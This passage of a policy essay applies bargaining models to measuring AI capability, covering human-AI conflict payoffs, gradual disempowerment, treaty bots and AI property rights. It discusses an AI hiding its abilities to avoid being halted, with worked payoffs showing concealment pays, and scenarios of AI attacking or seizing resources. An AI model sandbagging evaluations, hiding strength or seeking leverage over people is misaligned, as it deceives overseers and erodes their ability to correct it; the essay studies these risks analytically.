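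Stable institutions probably matter for measuring AI too. A secure democracy with trusted courts and a professional statistics office can argue about AI's share of production without armed conflict, and Strand and Urdal's results give it no reason to hide the figure. Rival states have no court or parliament above them to impose a new division when their relative strength changes. Publishing a precise measure of which country's AI was ahead might therefore be more dangerous between them, although the study compared conditions within countries, not international relations.

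Bosnia's experience also applies to any rule that ties a reward to a figure, such as a dividend that begins when AI's share of output passes 2%. Bosnian parties fought over whether the 1991 census or a new one should determine each group's share of posts, and companies and politicians could fight over which measure of AI should trigger the dividend. Making the reward depend less on the figure would reduce disputes over measurement, whether or not the result was fairer.

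Northern Ireland's solution would be harder to adopt. It can do without quotas because elections show how much support each side has, and neither side can quickly produce new voters. If digital minds could vote, copying them would make an election as easy to manipulate as a headcount.

Studies of AI policy itself will also have to deal with selection bias. Countries where AI has already disrupted work may be the first to measure it, while countries with little to worry about may never do so. A simple comparison would then show more unrest in the countries that measure AI, even if the figures had helped to reduce it.

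Kenya's small groups may be the most useful comparison for anyone trying to protect people. Most of the case for not counting assumes that humans hold the larger share and want to avoid a challenge to it. If AI came to do most of the work, humans would be the small group, asking for protection because their share had shrunk. They would then need the figures, including those from before the change.

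## What happens when strength shifts unseen

A small group that asks for protection is more likely to get it if refusing would harm the other side. Political scientists analyse this kind of leverage with a bargaining model developed to explain wars. Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer some division to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why they may fight anyway. Each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, and a deal that suits both sides now may not bind them later.

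### The range of peaceful deals

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to humans and a future kind of AI that has goals that conflict with people's, can plan around what people will do, and is about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain. No AI system fits this description today, but the same arithmetic applies to a company or state that owns the strongest AI. "Conflict" can mean any damaging contest, such as a strike, a forced shutdown of data centres or a war.

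Suppose AI and humans have a total value of 1 to divide. In a conflict, AI would win with probability p, the fighting would destroy a fraction d of the total, and the winner would take the rest. On average, conflict would give AI p(1 − d) and humans (1 − p)(1 − d), so each side would accept any deal that gave it more. The *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to conflict, runs from an AI share of p(1 − d) to one of 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Its width is d whatever the value of p, because the sides can divide what they save by not fighting.

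Suppose a law fixes AI's share at 10% of all resources, and conflict would destroy 20% of them. If AI would win a conflict with probability p and the winner would take everything left, AI's expected share from fighting is 0.8p. AI therefore expects to gain from conflict once p exceeds 0.125.

The time this takes depends on how fast AI's *odds* grow, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Suppose the odds start at 0.02, or one chance in 51. If they grow 2% a year, as the relative size of an ethnic group might, AI will begin to gain from conflict after about 99 years. If they double every year, this will take less than three years.

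| Year | AI's odds | AI's chance of prevailing | AI shares that would keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7% | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 14% | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 24% | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 39% | 0.31 to 0.51 |

In year three, p is about 0.138, and any AI share from 0.11 to 0.31 would avoid conflict. Humans could raise AI's share to 0.12 and keep 0.88, whereas conflict would leave them with 0.69 on average. But if they still rely on the year 0 value of p, they believe that conflict would bring AI less than 0.02. They will take a demand for 0.12 as a bluff and see no reason to offer anything.

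By year five, persuading the humans to be generous would no longer help. AI would refuse anything below 0.31, and humans who believed the old figure would fight rather than give up more than 0.22. A range of peaceful deals would still exist, but the humans would not know about it.

The yearly doubling is only an illustration. Quality-adjusted AI output in the United States has recently grown much faster than that, but nobody knows how output translates into a chance of prevailing.

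### Claims that nobody can check

An AI, or the company that owns it, could try to correct the old figure by announcing its real strength. Fearon explains why this may not work. A weak party also wants a larger share and would make the same announcement, so the other side would have no reason to believe either party.

Humans then have to gamble. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains that a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it. Suppose that in year five humans think there is a 60% chance that AI's odds have stayed at 0.02 and a 40% chance that they have doubled every year. An offer of just over 0.31 would satisfy even a strong AI and leave humans with about 0.69. If they kept AI's share at 0.10 instead, they would have 0.90 if AI was weak and an average of 0.49 from conflict if it was strong. That averages 0.74, which is more than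 0.69, so they would keep AI's share at 0.10 and accept a 40% chance of conflict.

With a reliable measurement, humans would concede 0.31 only to a strong AI, so they would average 0.82 and never fight. A strong AI would get about 0.31 from a deal and about the same on average from a conflict, so humans would bear the whole loss from the missing measurement. This result depends partly on letting humans make a single final offer. If AI also had some say over the terms, it would share the loss.

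No agency could publish p itself. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert an exam score into a chance of victory, and no earlier conflict between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems and people might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and leaders who regard AI as a docile tool might assume that they could not lose. Official figures on AI's capability, numbers and share of production would be proxies for its strength. They could show that it had changed since year 0, but both sides could still disagree about p.

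Better information does not always bring peace, either. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy Germany. If uncertainty had been the only problem, Britain would have made a sufficient offer once it understood what Hitler wanted.

### When a good forecast provokes an attack

Now suppose there are two periods. AI's chance of winning a conflict is 0.02 in the first, and everyone knows it will be 0.6 in the second. Whoever wins a conflict in the first period controls everything in both periods, except the fifth that the conflict destroys in each.

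If humans attack at once, they can expect 0.98 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.57. If they keep the peace, they get 0.90 in the first period. In the second, AI could get 0.48 on average by fighting, so humans have to concede at least that much and keep at most 0.52, for a total of at most 1.42. Humans therefore do better by attacking while AI is weak.

Both sides could do better still if AI promised to take no more than 0.33 in the second period and kept its promise. Humans would then prefer peace, and AI would get far more than the 0.03 it could expect from an early attack. But by the second period AI could get 0.48 by force, so it would have a reason to break its promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. Giving humans more in the first period would not solve it, because even if they received everything in that period,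 their total across both would be only 1.52, too little for them to prefer peace.

The result depends on assuming that both periods count equally and that humans care only about averages, so they are willing to take a 2% chance of losing everything. If conflict destroyed more than about 26% of resources instead of 20%, humans would do better with peace. The motive to attack early is stronger over a longer future. Powell shows that when both sides are patient enough, attacking early is worthwhile if the rise in p, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. Here the product is 0.58 × 0.8, or about 0.46, and d is 0.2. A rise in p from 0.02 to anything above 0.27 would be enough.

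Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, as a case of this kind. Between rival states, one state's expected lead in AI might create the danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them. The paper concludes that reassurance would be hardest if they were confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it. If they remained uncertain, reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

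Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the side that receives them. If AI's share consists of computing power, raising it from 0.10 to 0.12 may also raise p, which would let AI demand more. Goldstein expects the same problem with concessions on off-switches and any right of AI systems to improve themselves. Powell reports Fearon's result that two sides can settle such disputes without fighting as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in strength. The result fails if strength jumps, and Goldstein worries that AI systems sometimes acquire an ability suddenly as they grow.

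Limiting AI's growth is an alternative to attacking it. If humans could halt that growth and leave AI's share at 0.10, they would have 1.80 over the two periods and AI would have 0.20. Both sides would prefer that to an early attack, although AI would do better if it were free to grow. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capability as well as measuring it better. The two remedies depend on each other, because measuring AI's growth without limiting it could give people a clear warning and a reason to strike.

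Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, also considers it wasteful to halt the transition to more capable AI if a binding promise would have let both sides gain from it. But AI might later outthink whoever was supposed to enforce the promise. Mohseni therefore concludes that people should create such commitments while they can still halt the transition, since they would negotiate any later ones from a weaker position.

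### What ignorance prevents, and what it doesn't

If humans had never heard the forecast, they would expect to keep 0.90 in both periods. Peace would seem to be worth 1.80, so they would not attack. This is the strongest argument for preventing conflict by declining to measure AI. The outcome in the second period depends on whether humans find out how strong AI has become.

| What humans learn | What happens | Humans | AI | Total |
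|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast, in time to act | Humans attack in the first period | 1.57 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| AI's new strength, after it has grown | Humans raise AI's share to 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| Neither | AI attacks in the second period | 1.22 | 0.58 | 1.80 |

Someone who mainly wanted to avoid conflict would choose the middle row, but that would not preserve the human arrangement, because the human share would fall from 0.90 to 0.52. Humans do best on average in the first row, though these totals don't count the people an attack might kill. The last row is the worst for humans, and they end up there if they keep no figures and never discover the change in any other way.

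Not measuring AI's strength removes the motive for an early attack only if humans do not expect AI to grow stronger. People can suspect a shift without an official figure, particularly when companies announce new models every few months. Suppose they think p is equally likely to rise to 0.6 or stay at 0.02. If they know they will have a reliable measurement in the second period, they can concede then only if necessary. Peace is worth 1.61 on average, so they wait. If they expect to have no measurement, they will have to guess whether to concede, and their best choice will be to hold firm and risk a conflict. That lowers the average value of peace to 1.51, so they attack now.

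With the later measurement, humans attack only if they think the chance of a shift is above 61%, but without it that threshold drops to 40%. A government that tried to calm people's fears by no longer counting AIs could therefore make an early attack more likely, because people could no longer wait for the measurement before deciding whether to attack.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* offers some support for leaving future shifts in power uncertain. Standard models assume that states know how their relative power will change. In the paper's model, states estimate this from past and present capabilities, and the uncertainty makes war less likely than the standard models predict. Tests on past wars between states supported the model. But the states in the model keep updating their estimates, which requires information about present strength.

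In the worked example too, the forecast provokes an attack, while a measurement of current strength helps to avoid one. An agency would find it hard to publish the measurement without also making a forecast possible, because once it had published AI's share of production for three years running, anyone could extend the trend.

### Growth that somebody chooses

AI's strength has grown so far because companies and governments have decided to build data centres and train larger models. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power between states likewise result from decisions, in their case to invest in military power. In the paper's formal model, peace prevails when rivals can see an investment perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from making it.

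In the example, if AI's owners decide not to expand, AI keeps 0.10 in each period, for a total of 0.20. If they expand openly and humans attack, it can expect 0.03. If they expand without anyone noticing, it gets 0.58. The owners therefore do best not to expand when accurate figures would reveal it, but they gain by expanding in secret when there are no figures.

Parties that have done nothing are then in danger too. Debs and Monteiro find that when a state could hide military investments, its adversaries may attack without conclusive evidence that it has made any. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. A company with a large, windowless data centre and no published figures might face similar suspicion, even if it only stored photographs there.

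Deterrence works only if humans are able and willing to carry out the threat. It would also be weaker if growth came from thousands of firms each buying a little more computing power. No single firm's decision would change the balance, so a threat against all of them together might not restrain any of them. AI's growth would then be more like the unstoppable rise in the two-period example.

If a government stopped measuring AI, AI companies would still have their private information, and future AI systems might understand their own abilities better than any outsider. A weak AI would have a reason to exaggerate its strength if humans would concede more to a strong one, while a growing AI would have a reason to look weak if humans would attack one they knew was growing.

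Mohseni's model shows that concealment could also defeat an official measurement. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such systems are fairly rare, and hiding an ability takes little effort. Every highly capable AI then hides its ability, and evaluators learn nothing from the test. In the worked example, a growing AI receives a payoff of 0.58 if humans leave it alone and 0.03 if they attack. Even if evaluators caught half of all attempts at concealment, the AI would still gain about 0.27 by hiding. An AI that cared about people would also hide its abilities if it valued being allowed to continue, so concealment would not prove bad intentions.

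Language models can already score badly on purpose when prompted or trained to, but Mohseni's result concerns systems that would decide to do so themselves. Mohseni suggests not basing the decision to halt on capability alone, which is an argument against one use of capability measurements rather than against measuring capability.

### The same shares, with less influence

People could also lose influence without conflict or the threat of it, while every official share stayed the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people direct them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A company that treats people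 badly enough loses its workers and customers, and a government that does so loses its taxpayers.

If AI replaced most human work, the second reason would disappear. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from workers' taxes. A month-long general strike would cost it almost 7 units. If workers supplied only 10 units and AI companies most of the rest, the same strike would cost less than 1. Workers would have as many votes as before, but ministers would have less to fear from ignoring them between elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens.

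Nobody has to plan this shift. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to faster competitors that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes people harder to employ and AI more attractive. Companies that profit from the change can then spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government, where officials hand decisions to automated systems because human judgement seems slow and expensive. People would keep their votes and formal authority, but these systems would make most of the decisions.

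Economic growth could make humans' loss of influence hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which people are richer than ever, through investments or state payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worked example, AI's legal share would still be 0.10 at that stage. Lebanon's fixed shares determine who holds offices with real power, but a fixed share for humans could end up guaranteeing them a majority in a parliament that no longer decided much.

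Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but say little about the resistance that could slow them, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries would also respond differently, and the European Union's labour protections might reduce the disruption.

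The objection is a good one against any claim that people will drift passively into irrelevance, but it is a weaker reason for confidence. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early, while people had lost only a little influence. Without figures, they would find it harder to know when to resist, and they might also act on a false alarm. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail.

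Others doubt that institutions will ever stop needing human work. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. The supply of AI is limited, so it would make economic sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to humans. Mohseni replies that people's work has to be worth more than the share they need. If AI could produce 70% of its output without people, it would give up at most the other 30% to keep their help. If it could produce 90%, it would give up at most 10%. If people need 30% to live as well as they did before AI, exchange doesn't protect them in either case, because their work is worth only that share in the first and less in the second.

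In that calculation, AI's capability does not matter. A more capable AI gains more from human help but can also do more without it, and the two effects cancel out. Mohseni therefore wants people to monitor how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and electricity, as well as what the systems can do.

AI could also make the economy so productive that people needed only a tiny share of it. If 5% were enough, exchange could protect them until AI could do 95% of its work alone. Mohseni accepts that growth would make people cheap to support, but points out that an AI that gained nothing from them and did not care about them would have no reason to give them even that small share. An AI with limited wants might leave people alone, but one that wanted ever more land and energy could legally outbid them.

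Kulveit and colleagues may also underrate votes and laws. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their support. But pensioners live in societies that run on other people's work, and no country has been in a position where hardly anyone's work is needed. States that get most of their revenue from oil come closest. Many of them give their citizens little say, though Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. However, oil never replaced Norway's teachers, police officers or civil servants, and AI might.

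## Choosing between open counting and none

An institution may fear both the disputes a figure can start and the loss of influence that can go unnoticed without one. It has other options besides publishing everything and counting nothing. The easiest is to publish the figure and leave the allocation as it is.

### Counting and changing nothing

The American Constitution requires a census every ten years and divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. Congress used to pass a new allocation after each census, and from the 1870s it always enlarged the House enough that no state lost a seat. Doing this after the 1920 census would have meant growing from 435 members to 483, but the chamber was already so crowded that members shared long tables. In January 1921 the House voted to stay at 435, which would have taken twelve seats from eleven states. The bill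 died in the Senate, where senators from those states apparently blocked it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now*. The old allocation stayed in force for the rest of the decade.

The 1920 census was the first to find that most Americans lived in urban places. In *About the 1920 Decennial Census*, the Census Bureau blames the failure to reapportion the House on rural members who feared losing power to the cities. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, analysed eight House votes from 1921 to 1929 and found a narrower motive. Members from states that would lose seats were about 38 percentage points less likely to support a new allocation than members from states that would gain them. After allowing for this and other factors, Napolio and Jenkins found no sign that members from rural districts were more opposed.

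Publishing the census did not settle the argument. Opponents said the First World War had drawn young rural men into city factories and inflated the urban figures, and a Missouri representative called the census "viciously inaccurate". Some members wanted to leave out noncitizens (Karlan, *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment, and Recovering Some Lost History of One Person, One Vote*). Civil rights leaders wanted to take seats from southern states that kept Black citizens from voting. About 15% of House votes in the 1920s had margins smaller than the twelve seats in dispute, so a new allocation might have changed the results.

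The growing states could not leave the House, so they fought for more seats from inside it. Gasaway's *Scale and the Electoral College* reports that delegations from California and Michigan demanded a new allocation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan pushed for a law to make future reallocations automatic, and Congress passed it in 1929. After the 1930 census, California went from 11 seats to 20, while 21 states lost seats.

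As part of the deal, the law's sponsor dropped an old rule that districts within a state should have roughly equal populations, which probably won over members whose allies would draw the new boundaries. Republicans whose party controlled their state's legislature were 23 points more likely to support the law than those in states where the opposing party controlled it. Mississippi soon had one district with fewer than 200,000 people and another with about 400,000. Equal districts did not return until the 1960s.

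The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also publishes figures without acting on them. Its members' votes depend mainly on their *quotas*, financial contributions that should reflect each country's weight in the world economy. The IMF updated its quota data every year from 2019 to 2025, but it last agreed to realign the quotas in 2010, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. Emerging and developing economies produce about 60% of world output but hold about 40% of the votes. A review in 2023 raised every quota by 50%, which left the shares unchanged.

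The 60% figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, those countries' share is much smaller, so members can accept the same data and still disagree about how large the gap is. Caixin Global's *China Renews Calls for IMF Quota Reform* (2025) notes that major shareholders can veto a change even when members agree.

The under-represented countries have complained and built alternatives. In September 2026, finance chiefs from the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, demanded a stronger voice, citing emerging economies' growing share of output (Reuters, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026). International Intrigue's *Is the IMF ready for reform?* reports that China has 18.9% of the world economy and 6.4% of IMF votes, and that it has launched a development bank. The Atlantic Council calls further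 fragmentation the path of least resistance.

AI companies are more like China than California, because they can move computing abroad if they dislike their treatment at home. Most workers cannot leave so easily. A published figure would help them argue for a larger share, but those who would lose could still block the change.

### A minimum for humans

If people expect their share of everything to keep falling, they could try to secure a minimum that does not depend on how many AI systems exist. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several such minimums, including one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for each person and about 10% of all accessible resources and wealth for humanity as a whole. They think the case for 10% is plausible but weaker.

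They also consider giving humans a much smaller slice, 0.01%, and the rest to digital minds that can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because the total would be so vast. Both sides could therefore accept it as insurance against getting nothing.

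The smaller guarantees become generous only after enormous growth. The table applies each guarantee to the resources in use at a given time, assuming a population of 8 billion, and shows when humanity's share would equal everything people use today.

| Guarantee | Humanity's slice | Growth needed | Time if the total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the total | 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 years |
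| 0.01% of the total | 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 13.3 years |
| One quadrillionth per person | 0.0008% | 125,000-fold | 16.9 years |

Before then, people would also need an absolute minimum, such as enough food, energy and housing for everyone. Another weakness of a percentage is that somebody has to measure the total. If resources come to 1,000 units and AI owners report only 600, people guaranteed 10% will get 60 units instead of 100. Someone therefore has to audit the owners, even though the guarantee doesn't require counting their AI systems.

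Courts could enforce a minimum while AI owners still needed the markets and legal protection of the courts' countries. Bostrom and Shulman suggest *treaty bots*, AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, for when that dependence ends. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together in a form both understood, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less capable side could build the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, but the less capable side might be unable to build one good enough.

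That favours negotiating early, as Mohseni recommends for any such commitment. But Bostrom and Shulman expect many treaty bots to need at least human-level intelligence. The time between an AI becoming able to enforce such a treaty and people becoming unable to check it could be short or nonexistent. A permanent enforcer could also preserve a tyranny or a badly drafted treaty, and Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many irreversible choices early.

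### Revising shares on a schedule

Under the 1929 House law, the next allocation of seats took effect unless Congress intervened, whereas previously the old shares had stayed in force until Congress acted. The process has run almost unchanged since 1941. The President reports the new allocation after each census, and the Clerk of the House notifies the states.

The IMF is also supposed to review its shares every five years, but they change only if enough members agree, so countries that benefit from the old shares can wait. The current review is due to end in 2028. The World Bank began its own review in 2025, and Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank Shareholding Review* (2025) describes the limited results of earlier ones. Vestergaard and Wade blame this partly on a rule that lets any shareholder veto a reduction in its share of the vote. Scheduled reviews that don't automatically adjust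 the shares can therefore change little.

A legislature could make an AI-related allocation automatic. For example, the portion of a pension fund's income that comes from taxes on AI companies could follow AI's measured share of production. It could also limit each change so that nobody lost too much at once. The IMF is exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, and the G-24, a group of developing countries, has asked for a related safeguard to protect small members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026).

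How often to count depends on how fast the quantity grows. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold between counts taken ten years apart. If a government wanted to count again before a quantity grew more than 25%, it could wait eleven years for a population growing at 2% a year, but only about four months for a quantity that doubled every year.

Limiting each change to the official share also creates a gap between it and the measured share. Suppose a group starts with 5% of the total, and the ratio of its size to everyone else's doubles every year. The table compares its measured share with its official share under three schedules.

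| Year | Measured share | Revised yearly, by at most 5 points | Revised yearly, by at most 20 points | Revised every five years, by at most 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 17% | 15% | 17% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 30% | 63% | 25% |
| 8 | 93% | 45% | 93% | 25% |
| 10 | 98% | 55% | 98% | 45% |

If the group's measured share were also its chance of winning a conflict that destroyed a fifth of everything, the 5-point limit would put its official share below the bargaining range in the third year. Yearly revision with a 20-point limit would avoid this, but it would leave everyone else with 2% after a decade. A schedule for AI would therefore also need a minimum share for humans, and would mainly determine how quickly their share fell to that minimum.

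Even when a rule is automatic, people can dispute its formula. After the 1940 census, two methods of rounding gave a single House seat to different states. A Congress controlled by Democrats chose the method that gave it to solidly Democratic Arkansas instead of mostly Republican Michigan. The choice between measuring AI investment and measuring the work AI does would have much larger effects.

Such a schedule is easiest to adopt before anyone knows who will lose. The 1929 law relied on a future census, but members of Congress from states that had stood to lose seats after the 1920 census could guess the result. They were about 64 points less likely to support the law. AI companies and unions can already make similar guesses about AI's share of production.

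### Counting in confidence

If people are worried about the exact figure, a body that every side trusts could count privately and report only whether the total had passed a certain level. Suppose three companies run 3, 4 and 5 million AI instances, and the level is 10 million. The body would announce that the total had passed 10 million, and a legislature could then begin a review without any company having to publish its own number.

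Even from this report, the company with 5 million instances learns that its two rivals have more than 5 million between them. If the inspectors reported every extra million, anyone could follow the total closely, and the dates on which it passed 10 million and 20 million would reveal how fast it was growing. Reporting at levels further apart would reveal less but also warn people less often. If each level were ten times the last and the total doubled every year, more than three years would pass between reports.

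Human inspectors might leak the figures, as somebody did with Kenya's ethnic results. The digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose would forget them after reporting. They add that its source code could be public, so that all sides could check how it worked. Public code would be enough to check a simple program that adds up company records, but not an inspector built like today's AI models, whose goals nobody can read directly. Companies might also use cryptography to hide things from the inspector.

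Making the inspector forget what it saw protects the company's secrets, but it also means nobody can re-examine the evidence if the company disputes the report. Another inspector could repeat the search, but by then the company might have switched off half its instances. The inspector could instead leave a sealed record that only a court could open, which would allow an appeal but bring back some risk of a leak.

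Most citizens could not check an inspector themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could rely on authorities they already trust, as long as those authorities can verify an AI's honesty and the AIs they choose agree. If inspectors chosen by a union, an industry group and a government all reported that the total had passed 10 million, few people would have a good reason to doubt it. The three would probably agree on the method more easily before they knew the result.

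Confidential counting would work best where competitors or rival states feared revealing their strength to each other. It would do less for workers who wanted a precise figure to organise around. It would also achieve little if no decision depended on the report.

### Property and contracts instead of shares

The parties could also agree on rules that apply whatever their relative strength. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs contract and property rights. They support the proposal with a game in which humans and a moderately powerful AI can each attack the other or leave it alone.

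| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. Giving an AI a legal right not to be shut down would not help much either. Humans would be worse off whenever they honoured that right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

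Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than a successful attack. Neither side needs to know exactly who is stronger, as long as both expect the trading to continue.

This calculation gives later trades the same value as immediate ones. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the gain from attacking. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they write that discounting later trades would generally just mean more of them were necessary. Trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade or the trades are larger. Mutual attack also remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does best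 to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AI systems rights would signal that humans intended to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups would soon be able to do all of the others' work.

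Salib and Goldstein agree with Noah Smith that trade could continue even then, but add that this depends on what AI systems are short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. An AI short of energy might do better by seizing the power supply, because keeping people alive would use up what it needed most.

The proposal would let a government stop setting shares, but it would require a lot of measurement. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems rights to privacy, unsupervised copying and self-improvement, because each could change the balance of strength or hide a change. They suggest that AI systems could be required to disclose information to regulators, record how they use computing power and hand over copies of themselves. The rights they would grant should also be in place before an AI becomes a serious threat, which is hard to time without good tests of AI capability.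 They would rather grant these rights too early than too late, although they accept that the rights might be hard to withdraw once AI systems owned property throughout the economy.

Some experts worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances one party's rights against another's, and that fair procedures could authorise a shutdown. This argument is persuasive when there is time for a hearing, but a fast-moving system could do its damage first, so the law would have to allow an emergency shutdown with a hearing afterwards.

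*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its *weights* (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. This could make the number of AI systems matter again. If an AI made 1,000 copies of itself and each owned the computing power it needed, together they could claim 1,000 times as much as the original. Property claims could become as impossible to satisfy as the welfare claims Shulman and Bostrom warn about. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to tell copies apart as legal persons.

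The paper also considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might join such an agreement only for as long as it was useful. It answers that AI systems would want protection from each other as well as from humans. That gives them a reason to keep an agreement among themselves, but they could leave people out of it. Property rights would not preserve current economic shares either, since AI systems that traded well could end up owning most of the economy.

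### How to judge a policy of not counting

The case for declining to count depends first on the allocation the institution wants to protect. If a law already fixes that allocation, the missing figure may make little difference. If the allocation changes by itself, as wage-tax receipts do, declining to count cannot preserve it. The case also depends on who has the figure anyway, because a policy that leaves only one side informed will mostly help that side.

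The faster the change, the more often the institution should review the policy, and it can use proxies for warning between reviews. It should also state in advance what finding would make it start counting, and choose one that people can observe without the missing figure. A promise to start when AI reaches 20% of production is useless if nobody measures that share.

The finding also has to come early enough. Suppose a finance ministry wants official figures before AI reaches 20% of production, and needs two years to set up the surveys. On the fastest growth path worked out earlier, it would have to begin when AI's share was about 4%, less than two years after the starting point of 0.8%. The ministry would have to estimate in advance how much data centres would earn, or how much electricity they would use, when AI's share reached that 4%.

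The table applies these questions to three imaginary policies.

| | AI capability | AI instances | AI share of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A regulator stops testing models | A statistics office does not count running copies | A finance ministry publishes no estimate |
| Allocation it protects | Decisions that the law reserves for people | Votes and payments that only humans receive | The division of taxes between wages and profits |
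| Who has the figure anyway | Developers | Companies that run the models | Nobody has the total, but firms know their own part |
| How fast it moves | Companies release stronger models every few months | Companies can start thousands of copies in minutes | It could rise fivefold in two years |
| Proxies to watch | Safety incidents and the length of tasks that companies leave to AI | Electricity use and chip sales | Spending on AI, hiring and wage-tax receipts |
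| Finding that should end the policy | An AI does a dangerous task that the rules assume only experts can do | A court or legislature grants AI systems anything per head | Wage-tax receipts fall while output grows |

The regulator's policy is the hardest to defend, because developers would keep testing for their own purposes and might be free to release a dangerous model. If the regulator worries that published scores would encourage a race or alarm a rival state, it could test models confidentially and announce only that a model had exceeded a dangerous level of capability.

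The statistics office has a better case for not counting if the law already bars AI systems from voting and receiving payments. But it should keep the ability to count. It could require companies to store records of their agent-hours without collecting those records itself, so that it could produce a figure quickly if a court recognised AI systems as persons or researchers found good evidence that the systems had interests.

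The finance ministry's policy would fail even on its own terms, because staying silent about AI's share of the economy would not stop wage-tax receipts from falling. Falling receipts would also be a later warning than companies spending more on AI while hiring fewer people. If the ministry could not measure AI's share precisely, it could publish a range, such as 1% to 3%. That range would be too wide to set a tax rate, but it would give the government time to find another way to fund pensions.
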